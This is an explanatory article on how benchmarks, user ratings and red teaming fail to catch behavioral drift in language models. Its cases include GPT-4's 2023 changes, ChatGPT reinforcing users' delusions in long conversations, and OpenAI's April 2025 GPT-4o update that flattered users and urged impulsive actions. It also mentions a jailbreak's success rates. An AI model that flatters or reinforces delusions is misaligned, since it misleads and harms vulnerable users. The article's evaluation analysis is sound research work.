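# Limits of output-based AI evaluation: why benchmarks, user ratings and red teaming miss behavioral drift over time

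## What behavioral drift is and what the four common tests measure

Behavioral drift is any change over time in how a deployed AI system tends to behave, intended or not. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and the software people use to access them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version flattered users. Most of the company's tests before release had looked good.

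Developers usually test AI systems by judging the text the systems produce and the actions they take, without examining their internal workings. The four common forms of this output-based evaluation are benchmarks, preference ratings, red teaming and user satisfaction. Each can describe a system well at the time of testing. But drift is a change over time, so a test can detect it only if someone repeats the test and the results are precise enough to distinguish a real change from chance.

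### Where drift comes from

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned during training. Given some text, the weights determine how probable each possible continuation is. Everything else in a deployed system either prepares the input text or carries out the computation. Change can therefore enter the system in five places.

The most obvious cause of behavioral drift is a change in the weights, which happens when a provider trains a model further or replaces it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that such a change can alter behavior anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the reason for retraining. (Kaplan's "disposition drift" is narrower than behavioral drift and covers a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction.) Compression also changes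 the weights, since it rounds them to fewer digits, though operators may think of it only as a way to make the model cheaper to run.

Serving software runs the weights, grouping requests into batches, spreading them over hardware and picking each next word from the probabilities. Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The paper reports a case where behavior drifted while the model identifier stayed the same, and it treats the serving date as part of the system being measured.

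The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, settings and memory. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that looked up customer profiles before approving requests. When the profile service began to time out, the software substituted old or default values. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no errors. The system had drifted without a visible failure, that is, without a fault that the operator's existing checks or alarms would detect.

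A long conversation changes behavior in a simpler way. The model receives the earlier turns again with each new message, so its fiftieth reply responds to very different input from its first. Eventually the oldest turns no longer fit in the context window. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that the system then behaves as if the lost instructions had never existed, with no signal that they are gone.

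The user population can change as well. Suppose a system fails on 1% of programming requests and 10% of medical ones. If medical requests grow from 10% to 40% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to 4.6%, even though the system would answer each request as before.

Of these five, only new weights change the model itself, and a common precaution against them is to fix the version in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that since the 4.6 generation each name refers to one fixed snapshot. Some earlier short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, are model aliases, fixed names that the provider can point at updated versions. A customer who avoids aliases is protected against unannounced new weights, but the customer's own harness, the length of conversations and the mix of users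 can still change.

### What the four tests measure

The tests differ in what they sample, and most of their blind spots follow from that.

| Test | Sample | When and by whom | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to a fixed set of tasks | Mostly before release, by developers or outside evaluators | How often one version, under one configuration, satisfied the scoring rule |
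| Preference rating | Single answers, or two answers to the same prompt | In training, before release and in daily use, by paid raters or users | That an answer pleased someone at that moment |
| Red teaming | Situations chosen because they might provoke harm | Mostly before release, by specialists or by programs | That a behavior is possible |
| User satisfaction | Ratings, complaints and continued use over many interactions | After release, by the operator | That the people still using the system appear content |

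A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run it again, but a single run measures a system only at one time and in one configuration. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with those of human assessors. Whether replacing GPT-4o Mini with its successor, GPT-5 Mini, improved agreement depended on the prompt. On one test collection, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. Many benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, so an update to the grader can change the scores of a system that has not changed.

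In preference ratings, a rater usually either picks the better of two answers or gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Either way, raters judge within moments of reading, before they have acted on the advice or found any error in it. Companies also use these reactions in A/B tests, where they give some users a new version, leave others on the old one, and compare the aggregate reactions. Pooling reactions loses further detail. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, combines each model's votes against all opponents into one rating. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that this loses whatever is specific to a particular pair. The pair that matters for drift is a model and its predecessor.

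Red teaming is a deliberate search for harmful or unwanted behavior by people or programs trying to provoke it. It is useful because some behaviors are too rare for ordinary prompts to reveal reliably. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 replies, a run of 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of showing it, but a service that sends ten million replies a day would produce it about 100 times. Red teamers improve the odds by choosing their inputs. Their success rate therefore reflects their skill and persistence, and cannot be used to estimate prevalence, which is how often the behavior occurs in real use. This also makes versions hard to compare. If an old attack fails on a new version, the tendency may be gone, or only that particular wording may have stopped working.

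Of the four tests, only user satisfaction routinely follows people over time, and it measures them more directly than it measures the system. Users who leave in annoyance drop out of the later figures. Pandey describes a content-ranking system whose stated goal was to provide useful material. Clicks rose for weeks while retention and trust declined, and staff took several weeks to notice. This is a professional observation without published data, and a ranking system is not a chatbot, but a convenient measure can stop tracking what it stood for in any product. Vinay claims, by contrast, that users notice falling quality long before monitoring systems do. Both accounts can be true if users notice the decline while the operator measures something else.

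### How a steady score can conceal change

A benchmark can miss many changes in behavior even when an operator repeats it faithfully, because its result is usually an average. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update makes 60 of the right answers wrong and 60 of the wrong answers right, the score stays at 70%. The product is nevertheless worse for anyone who relied on the 60 lost answers. The update has caused 120 flips, which are questions that one version answers correctly and the other doesn't, and they make up 12% of the test.

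Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on running language models safely, propose a statistic that captures this:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives, gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces, and D is the probability that two successive versions produce different outcomes. Abbas and colleagues have in mind outcomes such as answering, declining or passing the case to a human. If the outcome is simply "right" or "wrong", D is the flip rate, 12% in the example. A high D is not necessarily bad, since an update may improve outcomes, but somebody should look at the requests whose outcomes changed. D detects only changes between categories, so under right/wrong scoring, a change from a plain correct answer to a fawning but correct one does not count.

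The classic example of this in practice is model compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with compressed copies of themselves on seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points under all six compression schemes, but under five of them a substantial share of answers flipped, up to 13.6%.

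Gains and losses nearly cancel because compression changes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Otherwise, random changes should lower the score, since a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues traced the difference to the margin between a model's top option and its runner-up. Compression adds a little noise to the probabilities, which is enough to swap the two only where the margin is small, and margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A third or more of the changed wrong answers can be expected to become correct, which roughly offsets the right answers lost.

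To see whether the flips mattered in practice, Dutta and colleagues also gave the models 80 two-part open-ended tasks, which GPT-4 graded. Most compression methods lowered the largest Llama 2 model's marks by about 5%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the compressed models ignored instructions and rambled more often. They treat flips as a warning that behavior differs, which may or may not cause harm in a given use. Their count of flips leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another; including those would have raised it by 43% on MMLU.

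Unlike compression, which is meant to leave behavior unchanged, ordinary upgrades raise scores, but they also introduce errors on questions the earlier version answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five real updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in a commercial model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human assessors more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly.

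Some flips are noise rather than drift. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets a question right nine times in ten will differ in correctness between two runs 18% of the time, even if nothing has changed. What Kaplan calls a null test measures this noise by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% at which single versions of OpenAI's models gave a different answer when asked again. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, applies the idea to serving conditions. It reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders to count the flips that occur without compression. Part of the 12% in the example could be this kind of noise.

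Asking each question several times separates real changes from random variation better than asking it once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions ten times each to successive versions of two small open models. Scores rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, while 21% and 28% of the questions changed by more than measurement error would explain. For the first model, Cacioli compared this method with the usual practice of collecting one answer per question, which missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. A quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. For the second model, randomly relabeling the versions could produce at least as many worsened questions as Cacioli found.

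### How large a change a test can detect

The overall score has noise of its own, and its size is easy to calculate. If a system answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from the value that an endless supply of similar questions would give, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. When two versions each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions, both scores are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.05 points.

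*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use the standard error to calculate the detectable change, the smallest change a test would reliably pick up. By convention, evaluators call a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. But a test would detect a true change of exactly that size only half the time, because chance lowers the observed difference as often as it raises it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. With separate question sets, the example test therefore reliably detects a change of about 5.7 points and often misses smaller ones.

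Giving both versions the same questions makes smaller changes detectable without adding questions. Much of the noise comes from which questions are in the set. A hard question tends to be hard for both versions, so that part of the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one version's result from the other's on each question. In the example, the difference is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 60 and 0 on the other 880. The standard error of the average difference is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points, where 0.12 is the flip rate, and the detectable change falls to about 3.1 points. Even flips that cancel in the score make a net gain or loss harder to detect, because they raise the standard error.

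Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise further. For the same 164 programming problems that Sheng and Lu used, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the 5% significance threshold if the evaluator ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. These thresholds apply to a single result; the change detectable 80% of the time is larger. Dependence among questions increases the noise. Miller found that when a test asks many questions about one passage, the true standard error could be three times the figure calculated as if the questions were independent.

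A report of "no change" therefore needs a confidence interval. If the two versions in the example get the same score on the same 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval still runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 2 points, and it applies only to the skill the questions test.

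## ChatGPT under an unchanged name, 2023 and 2025

In July 2023 three researchers reported that GPT-4, one of the two models behind ChatGPT, had changed greatly in three months while keeping its name. The change was far too large to be noise. The test behind the best-known figure could not show that GPT-4 had become less capable, though many readers took the change as proof that it had.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

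*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions of each model, labeled by date, through its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. The final version of the paper covers eight tasks, including arithmetic, opinion polls, programming and a US medical licensing exam. Each version answered the same questions under the default instructions, with little randomness in its choice of words.

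The result that drew the most attention came from asking whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime, with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. In the final version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 of these questions fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out any steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's March accuracy dropped to 59.6% and its June accuracy hardly changed.

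The first version of the paper reported a much steeper fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, because all 500 numbers it tested were prime. The score on such a set is the share of questions to which a model answers "prime", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. For the final version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, so a model that always gives the same answer now scores 50%.

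| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. This change in its default answer looked like a 95-point drop in accuracy on the all-prime set. On the balanced set, accuracy dropped 33 points, because the June version got 476 more primes wrong but 147 more composites right.

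Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had noticed the problem in the first version and run the missing half of the test, using 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and equally bad at the task.

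The two teams chose their composites differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 70.4% of composites that the March version got right in the final paper. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called every number prime unless it had such an ending would score about 84% on the balanced set, the same as GPT-4 in March. The paper's examples fit this pattern but don't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. The March version rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because 5 divides it, but it wrongly stated that 3 does not divide 4,323. The score of 84% is therefore weak evidence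 that GPT-4 could ever test for primes in general.

### Behavior and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection rests on a distinction between capability and behavior. A model may be able to do something and still fail to do it in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which is long and expensive, and developers do not repeat it for an existing model. Behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers do regularly. An updated model can therefore be expected to behave differently while keeping most of its capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the paper had shown only that.

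The programming results support them. Chen and colleagues gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against tests, and asked for the code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly, and LeetCode could not run programs containing them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the marks, tested again, and found that GPT-4's pass rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

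Chen and colleagues still counted the new formatting as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code and nothing else. A company whose software passed GPT-4's answers straight to another program would have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point. Users build their work around prompts that they have found to work, and an update can break those prompts even if the model can still do the job when asked differently. OpenAI's dated versions protected users only temporarily, because the company kept each one available for a few months.

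The dispute over prime numbers remained open because the evidence did not establish that GPT-4 had either lost or kept an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor said in a talk in October 2023 that the newer models needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. Showing this for primes would require a prompt with which the June version succeeded, but it scored about 51% with both of the prompts that Chen and colleagues compared.

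Small formatting differences had large effects elsewhere in the study too. GPT-4's compliance with a request to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mainly because the June version wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter. Its score on factual questions that required several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often replied in a form that the software around it could not read. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at one skill and much better at the other.

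Other changes had little to do with accuracy. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 dangerous or offensive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June. GPT-4 also gave opinions much less often, answering 97.6% of 1,506 poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its score on the medical exam fell by only about 4 points, from 86.6%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

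### ChatGPT on its website and through the API

Most researchers test ChatGPT through the API, which lets software hold thousands of conversations automatically, but most people use the website or the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether ChatGPT behaves the same way in both settings. They focused on chatbots encouraging users' delusions over long conversations, a subject that had become urgent in the summer of 2025, when news reports described such cases.

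The study compared ChatGPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn that April, with ChatGPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August. Each model went through the same 14 conversations on the website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The opening messages included suspicions about vaccine contracts, signs of mania and half-formed scientific theories. Kimi K2, another language model, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led but to let the chatbot introduce any delusional ideas. On the website, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand, using new accounts and temporary chats so that no conversation would affect another.

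Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded all 1,120 replies. They looked for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and one reply could contain several instances. The table gives the human graders' average points per reply, with standard errors in parentheses for the totals.

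| | All negative behaviors | All positive behaviors | Reinforcing delusions | Sycophancy | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 6.59 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.57 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

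ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. It received 1.7 times as many negative points and suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often. Assuming the conversations are independent, the gap in negative behavior is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT-5 showed more positive behavior through the API, but that gap is about 1.8 standard errors and could be noise.

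These differences can mislead someone who uses the API to judge an update. Through the API, negative behavior fell by 85% from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, and positive behavior rose 17-fold. On the website, negative behavior fell by 69%, and the increase in positive behavior was within the margin of error. The update improved behavior in both places, but the API results overstated the improvement for ordinary users.

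OpenAI's documentation presented the API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the same underlying model can behave differently if the provider changes its hidden instructions, fine-tuning, tools or safety filters. ChatGPT can also change models mid-conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before they answer. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that this happens when a researcher queries ChatGPT-4o through the API.

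The direction of the scores is more reliable than their exact values. The two human graders agreed only moderately on the positive and negative totals for each reply, with a correlation of 0.52, and less on sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.21. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main comparisons still came out the same way whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used. Another weakness is that Kimi K2 simulated the user, and nobody had checked its messages against those of real people in distress. In one conversation it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while it kept typing, and ChatGPT-5 responded as if this were plausible.

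### A reversal behind the same alias

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025, using the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. They compared the results with those from the SpiralBench benchmark in mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's release. Samuel Paech, who created SpiralBench, is a co-author of the study, which borrowed much of its design from the benchmark.

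In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behavior. In October, on the same 14 opening messages and with GPT-5 again as the grader, it showed more positive than negative behavior, by a similarly wide margin. The August results came from an earlier project, so a difference in procedure might have caused some of this change. But ChatGPT-4o, tested through its own alias in the same two projects, scored about the same in both months. A change of procedure large enough to reverse ChatGPT-5's results would probably have affected ChatGPT-4o's too.

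The most likely cause is an update that OpenAI deployed on October 3 to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model's August 15 and October 3 versions. In difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. In conversations about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

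OpenAI did not have either test when it released the August version, and ran them on that version later. On the eleven content-safety tests it already had, scores moved by at most 12.5 points between August and October, and one fell slightly. A company that relied on those tests would have seen a modest improvement and missed the largest change. The August scores on the new tests exaggerate how badly ChatGPT usually behaved, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in real conversations about mental health.

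User satisfaction would have been even less likely to reveal the change. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if ChatGPT's replies to all of those messages changed completely, average satisfaction across all users would barely move.

Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that such reversals make safety testing "practically for naught", because behavior can change while the model and version stay the same. The snapshot behind the unchanged name was almost certainly different. A test result remains informative about the snapshot that produced it, but researchers who use an alias may not know which snapshot that was.

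The meaning of an alias can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, the documentation page for the alias in the study, now says the alias points to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", so anyone who still uses it to study ChatGPT is testing an old model. A newer alias, chat-latest, follows the current ChatGPT model. In *Chat Latest*, OpenAI warns that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly and recommends a different model for developers' products.

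### How far safety scores move between releases

The October update was meant to change how ChatGPT handled one kind of conversation. Scores for safety and truthfulness can also change a lot between ordinary releases. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic text and the refusal of unsafe requests, and phrased every question in three ways.

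Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next, compared with 2.2 points in simulations where only chance affected the scores. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Gemma's score on a test of social bias stayed near 31% for two releases and then jumped to 65.0%. The published scores changed by an average of 11.3 points for the Qwen family but only 3.7 for the Mistral family.

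Some releases were larger models than their predecessors, but size does not explain the result. The average was still 7.7 points when Fan and colleagues compared only releases of equal size. The scoring may explain part of it. One of the three ways of prompting invited the model to reason before answering, but the researchers cut off every reply after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A release that reasoned at greater length could have lost points without becoming less truthful, much as GPT-4 lost points for its formatting marks. Fan and colleagues also modified four of the five benchmarks and tested only fairly small models. They conclude only that a safety score applies to the release tested, and that developers should measure it again for the next one.

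### Change within a conversation

Even when the snapshot stays fixed, a model's behavior can change over the course of a conversation. In Kirgis and colleagues' website tests, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 scored almost the same for suggesting outside help, at 0.81 and 0.85 points per reply. But ChatGPT-4o made most of its suggestions early, with a peak at the fourth turn, and made fewer after that even as the simulated user became more delusional. ChatGPT-5 started with few and made more as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first few turns of a conversation, but around the seventh it "switched and started to escalate rapidly".

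With 14 conversations per model, the standard errors are large, about 0.37 for ChatGPT-4o's score and 0.27 for ChatGPT-5's. The two totals may therefore differ more than they appear to, and the exact turn when each model peaked means little. Still, the contrast in timing fits the other results. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree in the first few turns, and a wide gap opened only in the second half. A test that stopped after three or four turns would have missed most of the improvement on these behaviors. Test length also affects the comparison between the website and the API. ChatGPT-4o started out better behaved on the website, but its advantage on reinforcing delusions and escalation had disappeared after turn 15.

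OpenAI had acknowledged a similar weakness that August in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened. Two months later it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further updates for cases where signs of danger emerge gradually.

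Programmers often have much longer sessions with AI systems than the 20 turns in this study. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions, the longest with 2,484 user turns, from 29 people using Claude Code or Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. They wanted to know whether a model still answers like a neutral assistant after hours of such work. For example, a model asked for its favorite programming language may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a long session.

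Asking such questions during a session would influence the rest of it. The researchers therefore copied the session at a chosen point, put an unrelated question to the copy and then discarded it. To separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 means fully assistant-like. The result is a drift gap:

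drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models at different points in one session of 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Among Anthropic's models, it ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude wrote the replies in the original session, so for models from other companies the gaps measure how they react to Claude's text. Those models may drift differently after their own replies.

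Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first point measured, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterward. It persisted when the coding agent compacted the session, replacing the older part with a summary to free up space. Over 169 compactions, the average change was only 0.03 points. Text from unrelated coding sessions produced a similar shift, so exposure to real coding work seems to be enough to change a model's manner, whatever the particular history of the session.

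The size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the larger analysis, had an average gap of 0.165 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, but even the sign of the gap varied between graders. Measurements that need no grader provide firmer evidence. After the long session, the four Anthropic models more often broke a simple instruction to give one command and no other text, and several models from other companies wrote replies at least ten times as long as their replies after filler. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly. When the models continued the coding task itself, the session helped them choose the right details for their next step. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the information about the task in the session.

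Nearly all the models returned to the neutral manner after a short message that reminded them they were AI assistants without preferences and gave an example of the required format. On other strict formats, though, an inserted exchange with the same structure worked just as well without mentioning the model's identity, so the interruption may matter more than its content. Susceptibility still varies widely among recent models. When Ding and colleagues extended the test in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest they reported, while GPT-6 had almost none.

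## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good ratings for a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI compared an update to GPT-4o with the existing version before releasing it, whereas most of the comparisons described so far took place after release. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days after the rollout began, the company concluded that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

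The fullest account of the case is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle and did not announce them in advance. By Sunday, the company was convinced by early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. Such edits are quick but affect behavior less than training does, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

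The problem went beyond compliments. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What the release checks found

OpenAI's account lists the checks that an update goes through, with the A/B test last.

| Check | What OpenAI uses it to find | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at math, coding and chat, as well as personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
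| Expert spot checks | Problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also bad answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Red teaming | Known harms and new risks, in frontier models or risky new products | No result reported |
| Small A/B test | Users' thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

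None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, discourages it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly assumed that the user meant harm, whereas a flattering model gives poor advice to users who usually mean well. Red teaming was also poorly suited to finding the problem, since this model flattered people in ordinary conversations, without provocation. OpenAI does not say whether it red-teamed the update.

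The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They talk to each new model and judge how it feels to use, a process OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake. But this one case does not show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than the metrics, because OpenAI does not say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

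### How training came to favor flattery

OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. When the signals favor different answers, their relative weights determine which answer scores highest overall.

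The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still cause trouble together. Suppose that the total reward is

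R = w₁P + w₂U

where P is the primary score, U is the score based on user feedback, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. A frank answer scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one scores P = 0.6 and U = 0.8. Two proposed changes would each move 0.06 of the weight from the primary score to user feedback.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
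| Either change alone | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.672 |
| Both changes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.674 | 0.684 |

Training still favors the frank answer with either change alone, but it favors flattery with both. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment, so how much each change contributed remains unknown. The role of the thumbs ratings is also somewhat unclear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes them as a regular part of training, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them.

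Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement, with and without a profile of the fictional user who had supposedly written them. Placing the profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Agreement counted as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A model that remembers more about its users may therefore become more sycophantic even if its rewards stay the same.

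### Why ratings favor agreement

Researchers had linked human ratings to sycophancy well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. The workers also favored truthful answers.

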